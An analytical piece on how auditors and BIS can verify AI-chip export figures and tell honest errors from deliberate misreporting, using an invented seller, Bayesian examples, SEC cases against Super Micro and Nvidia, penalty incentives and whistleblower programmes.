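Most customers will object to an auditor reading their job logs, which can reveal when a company is training a new model and how large that model is. The snapshots used for re-running are more sensitive, because anyone who copies one has the model. BIS needs neither the job logs nor the snapshots to apply its threshold. An auditor could inspect the allocation log on the provider's premises and take away only the totals and a list of covered companies and their chips.

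A provider could also give the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log without handing over the log. If a question came up months later, the auditor could ask for one day's entries and check that they matched the fingerprint. The provider couldn't change the log without being detected after learning what the auditor was looking for, though it could have falsified the log from the start.

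Re-running sampled intervals of training would need a sealed group of machines that both the developer and the checker trust. The developer would load the snapshot and data, and the machines would repeat the interval and output only the verdict. The two sides would have to inspect the equipment together and erase it afterwards. This is demanding but plausible for a few very large training runs, and would be far too much work to do for every cloud customer.

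Some chips, such as Nvidia's H100, already have a confidential-computing mode that keeps a customer's data encrypted outside the chip and the protected part of the server, so the provider can't read it. Banks and companies with valuable models have good reasons to want this. The provider can still count the chips and hours, which is enough to apply the 12 million TPP threshold. But it can't inspect the work to tell whether a customer claiming the recommender exclusion is ranking products or training a language model.

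## Telling an honest error from deliberate misreporting

If Tarnwick, the invented seller, reports shipping 35,000 fewer chips than left its stock, an auditor can say the reported figure is wrong. To call it deliberate misreporting, the auditor also needs evidence that someone at Tarnwick knew it was wrong. Shipping records seldom show what anyone knew, so the auditor usually has to start by looking for patterns in the errors.

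### Signs of intent

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Test that would exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| The errors favour the firm | Its counting rule leans one way | Recalculate every figure under one written rule and see whether the errors still favour the firm |
| An error returns after a correction | Staff fixed the total but not the software fault behind it | Repair the fault, then check whether anyone overrode the repair |
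| Figures cluster just inside a limit | Customers know the limit and stay under it | Compare the reported figures with the raw logs |
| Investors and regulators get different figures | The figures count different things | Trace the difference chip by chip |
| Records are missing | A reseller closed, or someone filed them badly | Get the other party's copy, and find out when the firm's copy disappeared |

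Reports that cluster just below a threshold may reflect lawful choices by customers rather than misreporting. Suppose a cloud provider has 15 Chinese customers that each rent between 700 and 800 Tarnwick chips. The BIS threshold of 12 million TPP falls at 750 chips, and the provider reports 14 of the 15 customers below it. If each customer were equally likely to fall on either side, this would happen about once in 2,000 times. Coincidence is therefore very unlikely, but a customer who knows the limit may lawfully rent 740 chips to stay under it. An auditor can tell which happened by checking the allocation log. If a customer was reported at 740 chips and the log also shows 740, the customer stayed within the limit, but if the log shows 780, someone changed the figure before reporting it.

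Missing records are more suspicious when they are concentrated in one place. Say an auditor traces 300 chips and can't find receiving logs for 12 of them. Nine of those 12 chips went through a reseller that handled only 20 of the 300. If logs went missing at random, that reseller would be missing fewer than one on average. The reseller may simply keep poor records, and a carrier's copy showing normal deliveries would support that. An innocent explanation would be much harder to find if computer records showed that someone deleted the files the day after the auditor asked for them. US export rules generally require firms to keep records for five years, so losing a recent file can break the rules even by accident.

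A recurring error should be judged with the same care. If Tarnwick removes the duplicate entries for the 900 chips it entered twice earlier, and another 600 duplicates appear six months later, the software may still be creating them. But if the company had installed a check that blocks duplicates, someone must have switched it off or overridden it, and the system should have recorded who did.

### Eight errors in the same direction

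Suppose an auditor recalculates Tarnwick's US shipments for eight quarters and finds that the company's figure was too high every time. A higher US figure raises the number of chips that Tarnwick may export to China, so all eight errors favour the company. Bayes' rule, applied here with invented inputs, shows how much this should raise the auditor's suspicion.

Assume that 5 percent of sellers are deceitful and that a deceitful seller has a 90 percent chance of producing eight favourable errors. If honest errors are as likely to hurt a seller as to help it, an honest seller has a 1 in 256 chance (½ multiplied by itself eight times). The chance that Tarnwick is deceitful is then

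*(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 1/256) ≈ 92%*

Now suppose that a quarter of honest sellers use a counting rule that always errs in their favour, such as counting by invoice address. They will produce eight favourable errors every time. The table shows what an auditor would find among 1,000 sellers.

| Sellers with eight favourable errors | If honest errors are random | If a quarter of honest sellers use a one-sided rule |
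|---|---|---|
| Deceitful | 45 | 45 |
| Honest, with a one-sided rule | 0 | 237.5 |
| Honest, with random errors | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Share who are deceitful | 92% | 16% |

The evidence against Tarnwick is the same in both columns, but in the last column about five out of six sellers with that record are honest. Even if only 1 percent of honest sellers used such a rule, the chance of deceit would fall from 92 percent to 77 percent.

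A single mistake can also produce all eight errors. The US total in the January 2026 rule accumulates from the first shipment, so if Tarnwick double-counted 900 chips in the first quarter, its total would be too high in every later quarter. An honest seller then has a one in two chance of eight favourable errors, and the chance of deceit is only about 9 percent. The auditor should therefore compare the chips Tarnwick added each quarter instead of the running totals.

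The counting rule therefore has to be settled before anyone judges intent. The auditor should get Tarnwick's rule in writing, recalculate all eight quarters, and apply the 92 percent calculation only if errors remain and still all favour the company. Tarnwick could also have chosen a one-sided rule to deceive. The auditor can check when it adopted the rule, whether it told anyone, and whether it uses the same rule where the result is unfavourable. A company that counts US sales by invoice address and Chinese sales by delivery address needs to explain the difference.

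### Comparing investor and regulator figures

Suppose Tarnwick tells investors that it has sold $320 million of T1 accelerators to Chinese customers. At $20,000 each, that is 16,000 chips, but Tarnwick has told BIS that it exported only 12,000 to China. The auditor should try to explain the difference before treating it as a lie.

| Step | Chips |
|---|---|
| Sold to Chinese customers, according to the investor figure | 16,000 |
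| Subtract chips that those customers installed in Malaysia | −2,700 |
| Subtract chips that customers paid for but Tarnwick hasn't yet exported | −900 |
| Expected exports to China | 12,400 |
| Exports reported to BIS | 12,000 |
| Unexplained | 400 |

Tarnwick should produce a list of serial numbers for each step, because otherwise it could choose whatever adjustments make the totals agree. The remaining 400 might come from a slightly wrong average price, since a price of $20,500 would remove nearly all of the gap, and serial numbers would also show whether that is the cause.

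Real figures need the same treatment. Nvidia assigns revenue to China by the location of the customer's headquarters and used to assign revenue to Singapore by billing address, while export licences are based on the chips' destination.

Finance staff and export staff often use separate databases, so two contradictory figures may simply mean that nobody compared them. Evidence that someone compared them is a better sign of deliberate misreporting than a large gap. If an executive received both figures in one email and approved both without asking why they differed, the auditor can establish who had both figures and when. Matching figures are weaker evidence of honesty than they seem, because both departments may have copied the same false entry.

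### What the SEC found at Super Micro and Nvidia

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has brought cases over misleading figures from two companies in the AI chip supply chain, although neither case concerned exports. Both companies settled without admitting or denying the findings.

*In the Matter of Charles Liang* (SEC, 2020) describes how Super Micro recorded revenue too early from at least fiscal 2015 through fiscal 2017. Executives pressed employees to maximise revenue at the end of each quarter. Employees sent goods to outside warehouses before customers were ready to take them, and Super Micro paid for the storage. They also knowingly shipped some goods that were incomplete or wrongly assembled. The company recorded more than $45 million of sales to one large customer before delivery, and more than $150 million too early from a distributor that often paid months late.

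These errors favoured the company, and many came at the end of a quarter. Sales can cluster then for innocent reasons, since buyers often hold out for a discount until the seller needs to meet its target. But that doesn't explain why some of Super Micro's customers had specified later delivery dates. An auditor of chip shipments could check for this by comparing dispatch dates in the last week of a quarter with the dates on customers' orders.

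The SEC (2020) found that Howard Hideshima, the former chief financial officer, had knowingly circumvented some of Super Micro's internal controls, but it did not find that the company had invented these sales. The SEC did not charge Charles Liang, the chief executive, with misconduct, but he had to repay $2.1 million in profits from selling stock. Super Micro paid a $17.5 million penalty.

The problem surfaced during the annual audit. Super Micro announced its fiscal 2017 results in August 2017 but then failed to file its annual report on time, which was the first warning to outsiders. In September it disclosed that its audit committee was conducting a review so that its outside auditor could finish the audit. The company concluded in November 2018 that investors could no longer rely on three years of its accounts, and it published corrected ones in May 2019.

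Nvidia's case involved a misleading explanation of revenue. In 2017, people were buying its gaming chips to mine cryptocurrency, which made demand depend on volatile crypto prices. Nvidia's gaming revenue was 52 percent higher than a year earlier in one quarter and 25 percent higher in the next. The SEC's *In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation* (2022) found that Nvidia had information that mining was a significant factor in this growth but left it out of both quarterly reports. Nvidia mentioned mining's effect on another part of its business, which gave the impression that gaming was largely unaffected.

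Nvidia paid $5.5 million to settle with the SEC under anti-fraud provisions that require only negligence (SEC, 2022). The SEC did not find that Nvidia had misstated its revenue or intended to deceive anyone. It also did not explain in its order what prompted the investigation. Analysts had been asking about cryptocurrency mining throughout the period, and Nvidia identified it in its February 2018 annual report as a significant factor, more than four years before the settlement.

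Nvidia could not tell which individual gaming chips had gone to miners, but its sales staff, particularly in China, reported what they were seeing, and employees made estimates based on assumptions. An export auditor should ask for similar internal estimates, because a company that can't trace a chip beyond its distributor may still have a good idea of where its products are going.

### The investor suit over Super Micro's exports

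Apurva Bhuva sued Super Micro on behalf of investors on 25 March 2026, six days after prosecutors announced the smuggling indictment. Her *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026) alleges that Super Micro failed to disclose that a significant portion of its server sales went to companies based in China, that these sales broke export law, and that its export controls had material weaknesses. The share price had fallen by 33 percent in one day before she sued.

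A judge combined the related suits in July, and the lead investors filed an amended complaint on 9 October. BLB&G's *City of Hialeah Employees’ Retirement System v. Super Micro Computer, Inc.*, a case summary by one of the investors' law firms, alleges that Super Micro told investors China accounted for around 1 percent of its revenue. One percent of its fiscal 2024 sales of $14.9 billion would be about $149 million. Prosecutors allege that $510 million worth of its servers went to China in a few weeks of 2025.

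Both figures could be accurate. The servers in the indictment went through a company in Southeast Asia, so if Super Micro classified sales by the buyer's address, those servers wouldn't appear under China. The investors would then have to show that Super Micro's executives knew where the servers were going, or were reckless about it. That is harder to prove than negligence, which was enough against Nvidia.

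The case also shows the limits of internal investigations. Super Micro's auditor, EY, resigned in 2024 after raising concerns about management's integrity. A special committee then examined revenue, export compliance and other matters, and found no evidence of fraud or misconduct by senior management or the board, according to the National Law Review. Prosecutors have since charged Liaw, a director, who has pleaded not guilty. Whatever the outcome of his trial, an auditor would want to know which records the committee examined and whether it compared them with outside records.

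### What counts as knowledge

US export rules define knowledge more broadly than everyday speech does, to include awareness of a high probability that something is true as well as certainty. Officials can infer that awareness when someone consciously disregards facts they know or deliberately avoids finding out more.

Suppose a Tarnwick sales manager is about to sell 2,000 chips to a new reseller in Malaysia. If the reseller's owner tells her the chips are going to Shanghai, she knows they will be diverted. If the reseller has no data centre, names a freight company as the final destination and offers to pay 20 percent above the list price, BIS can argue that she was aware of a high probability of diversion. BIS's case is stronger if she told a colleague not to ask questions. But if she asked questions, saw a genuine lease and confirmed the data centre was operating, she probably lacked knowledge,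 even if someone later moved the chips.

The rules don't set a percentage for "high probability". Even if they did, the 92 percent from the Bayesian example wouldn't establish legal knowledge, because it measures the auditor's suspicion rather than what the sales manager thought. Dated emails, warnings from staff and inspection records are better evidence of what the manager thought.

According to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Jensen Huang of lying about what he knew of chip diversion. Huang had denied in 2025 that there was any evidence of diversion, but he could have learned of it before he told senators otherwise. To test the accusation, an investigator would need the reports Huang had received by the time of his denial.

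BIS can fine a firm for exporting without a licence even if the firm didn't know it needed one, while a criminal conviction requires a wilful violation. US law also generally holds a company responsible for what its employees do in the course of their work if they act at least partly for its benefit. A dishonest sales team can therefore expose a company to liability even when the executive who signed the report believed it.

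A firm may also learn that a figure is wrong after reporting it. Export rules require anyone who has made a statement to BIS to notify it in writing when a material fact changes. If Tarnwick honestly overstates its US shipments in March, discovers the mistake in June and says nothing, the honest error becomes concealment. The duty to notify BIS therefore gives a company some reason not to look for mistakes. The rule against avoiding facts is meant to counter that, but it works only if officials can show that the company chose not to look.

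### Penalties and the incentive to confess

The maximum civil penalty is about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. *AI Technology Export Enforcement* (2026), an alert from the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, reports that BIS imposed the maximum in February 2026 in a $252 million settlement over chip-making equipment that reached a blacklisted Chinese company through South Korea. David Peters, who heads enforcement at BIS, told Congress that companies too often treat its penalties as "a mere cost of doing business" and asked for a higher maximum. By July, penalties for 2026 had already doubled from the previous year, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*.

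Firms that report their own violations get more lenient treatment. Under BIS's guidelines, revised in 2024, the starting penalty in an egregious case is no more than half the maximum if the firm disclosed the violation voluntarily. A deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation counts against the firm. In criminal cases, the Justice Department's national security division said in March 2026 that it would presume against prosecuting a company that discloses a violation voluntarily, cooperates fully and fixes the problem.

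Suppose Tarnwick discovers that it exported 500 chips too many, worth $10 million. The maximum penalty would be $20 million if BIS catches it and $10 million if it confesses. The table compares the average cost of staying silent with the cost of confessing, assuming that BIS always imposes the maximum.

| Chance that BIS finds out | Silence | Confession | Silence, if penalties double | Confession, if penalties double |
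|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $6 million | $10 million | $12 million | $20 million |
| 70% | $14 million | $10 million | $28 million | $20 million |

Doubling the penalties gives a firm more reason to confess if it expects to get caught, and more reason to stay silent if it doesn't. With or without the doubling, the firm should confess only if it thinks the chance of detection is above 50 percent, so better detection would encourage more confessions than higher fines alone. Extending BIS's time limit for bringing cases from five years to ten, as the agency has requested, would help because a firm would have to keep the secret for longer.

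Strict penalties still deter firms from lying in the first place. If BIS cut the penalty to $2 million for firms that confess, Tarnwick would confess even if it had a 30 percent chance of being caught, but it could also profit from breaking the rule. If it made $5 million by exporting the 500 chips, it could confess, pay the penalty and keep $3 million. BIS should therefore reduce the penalty for confessing only if the firm also gives up what it gained.

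Export officials could take back what a seller gained from a false report without proving intent. The SEC recovered Liang's stock profits under a law that requires executives to repay such profits when misconduct leads to corrected accounts, even if they took no part in the misconduct. If Tarnwick's error allowed it to export 500 chips too many, BIS could take the profit on those chips and deduct 500 chips from its next licence.

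The best balance is probably to impose no further penalty for an honest error that a firm corrects promptly, and to reserve the heaviest penalties for concealment. To qualify, the firm should have to report the error within a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, and before an auditor or BIS asks about it. Some dishonest firms will pass off lies as mistakes, but if they do so repeatedly, they will build up a record of errors that others can examine.

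Besides fines, a listed company that admits misreporting risks a fall in its share price, lawsuits and the loss of customers. BIS can't remove these other risks, but it could avoid adding to them by keeping small honest corrections confidential.

### Whistleblowers

Records can show that someone using a manager's account changed the destination of 500 chips from Shenzhen to Penang. They may not show whether the manager made the change, who asked for it or what reason they gave. An employee who was present may know all three. Employees may also know about sales that never entered the records, which an auditor has few other ways to find.

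Friling Law's *OFAC And BIS Violations* (2026) lists problems that employees often notice before management acts, including false invoices, overridden customer checks and pressure to "move quickly" despite warnings. It also notes that distributors and agents sometimes report violations after disputes over commissions or unpaid bills. A tip from someone with a grudge may still be true, so the auditor should treat it as a lead and look for records that support or contradict it.

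The United States has no single reward programme for people who report export violations, and the available programmes cover different offences. Friling Law warns in its December 2026 guide that reporting a violation doesn't automatically bring anonymity, a reward or immunity.

- The Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, can reward tips about violations of anti-money-laundering law and certain sanctions.
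- The Justice Department has run a pilot programme since August 2024. National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations*, an article by a law firm, includes export violations in its scope.
- The SEC rewards tips about securities violations, which could include a false shipment figure given to investors. Quinn (2026), in *Whistleblowers Welcomed*, puts its awards at more than $2.2 billion, from cases that produced more than $6.3 billion in penalties and repayments.
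- Under the False Claims Act, private citizens can sue on the government's behalf over evaded tariffs, and receive a share of the money. This might apply to a seller that evades the 25 percent tariff on H200s bound for China.

Congress has considered a programme for BIS itself. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Stop Stealing our Chips Act by 43 votes to 1 in April 2026, according to wtfvote.us' bill-tracking page, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The Senate passed the Act in May (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). It then still needed to pass the full House.

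The Senate's bill would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines that BIS collects because of their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. On a $252 million penalty, the reward would be $25 million to $76 million. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the whistleblower every 30 days. The bill would also guarantee confidentiality and forbid employers from dismissing or harassing employees who lawfully report violations.

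The rewards would work better against large companies than against smugglers. A fine on a shell company that disappears before paying would earn the whistleblower nothing. Many of the people who see chips being diverted work in warehouses and data centres in Southeast Asia, where a US ban on retaliation may be hard to enforce. The deadlines would also put more pressure on BIS, which already has more leads than it can handle. Even so, a few reliable insiders could save investigators a lot of work, especially if BIS had enough staff to pick out the useful tips.

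### From a query to a referral

Avellar and Grunewald recommend an investigation whenever there is reason to suspect a violation, and enforcement if the investigation confirms it. An auditor needs intermediate steps, because most discrepancies will turn out to be errors. Before the first count, the firm and the auditor should agree on how large a discrepancy will trigger a query, and on the deadlines.

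| Step | When to take it | What happens | When to go further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | A discrepancy exceeds the agreed size | The firm explains it within ten working days and supplies records | The firm doesn't answer, or its records contradict the explanation |
| Correction | The firm's figure is wrong | The firm corrects every affected figure, gives up any gain and repairs the cause | The error returns, or new errors keep favouring the firm |
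| Wider audit | Errors recur or important records are missing | The auditor draws larger samples and gets copies from carriers, suppliers and customers | Someone forged or deleted a record, or knew that a figure was false |
| Referral | There is evidence of deceit or obstruction | The auditor sends the file to BIS for export figures or the SEC for investor figures | The agency may bring in criminal prosecutors |

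An auditor can skip steps when the evidence is strong enough. An auditor who finds a forged waybill should refer the case immediately, because asking about it first would give the forger time to destroy the other copies. Even when the auditor suspects something less serious, it is sensible to secure the records before asking about them.

BIS could also limit the effect of a disputed figure while an audit continues. Suppose Tarnwick reports 40,000 US shipments and the auditor has confirmed 37,000. BIS could set the export ceiling at 18,500 instead of 20,000 until Tarnwick proves the other 3,000. Tarnwick could recover the difference by producing its records, but it would gain nothing by delaying the audit if it had misreported.

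In the Bayesian example, a 16 percent chance of deceit would justify a query and a correction, but an accusation would probably be wrong. A 92 percent chance would justify a wider audit, although about one in 13 sellers with that result would be honest. A referral should therefore set out the conflicting records, who saw them and when, and leave judgements about intent to investigators who can question people under oath.
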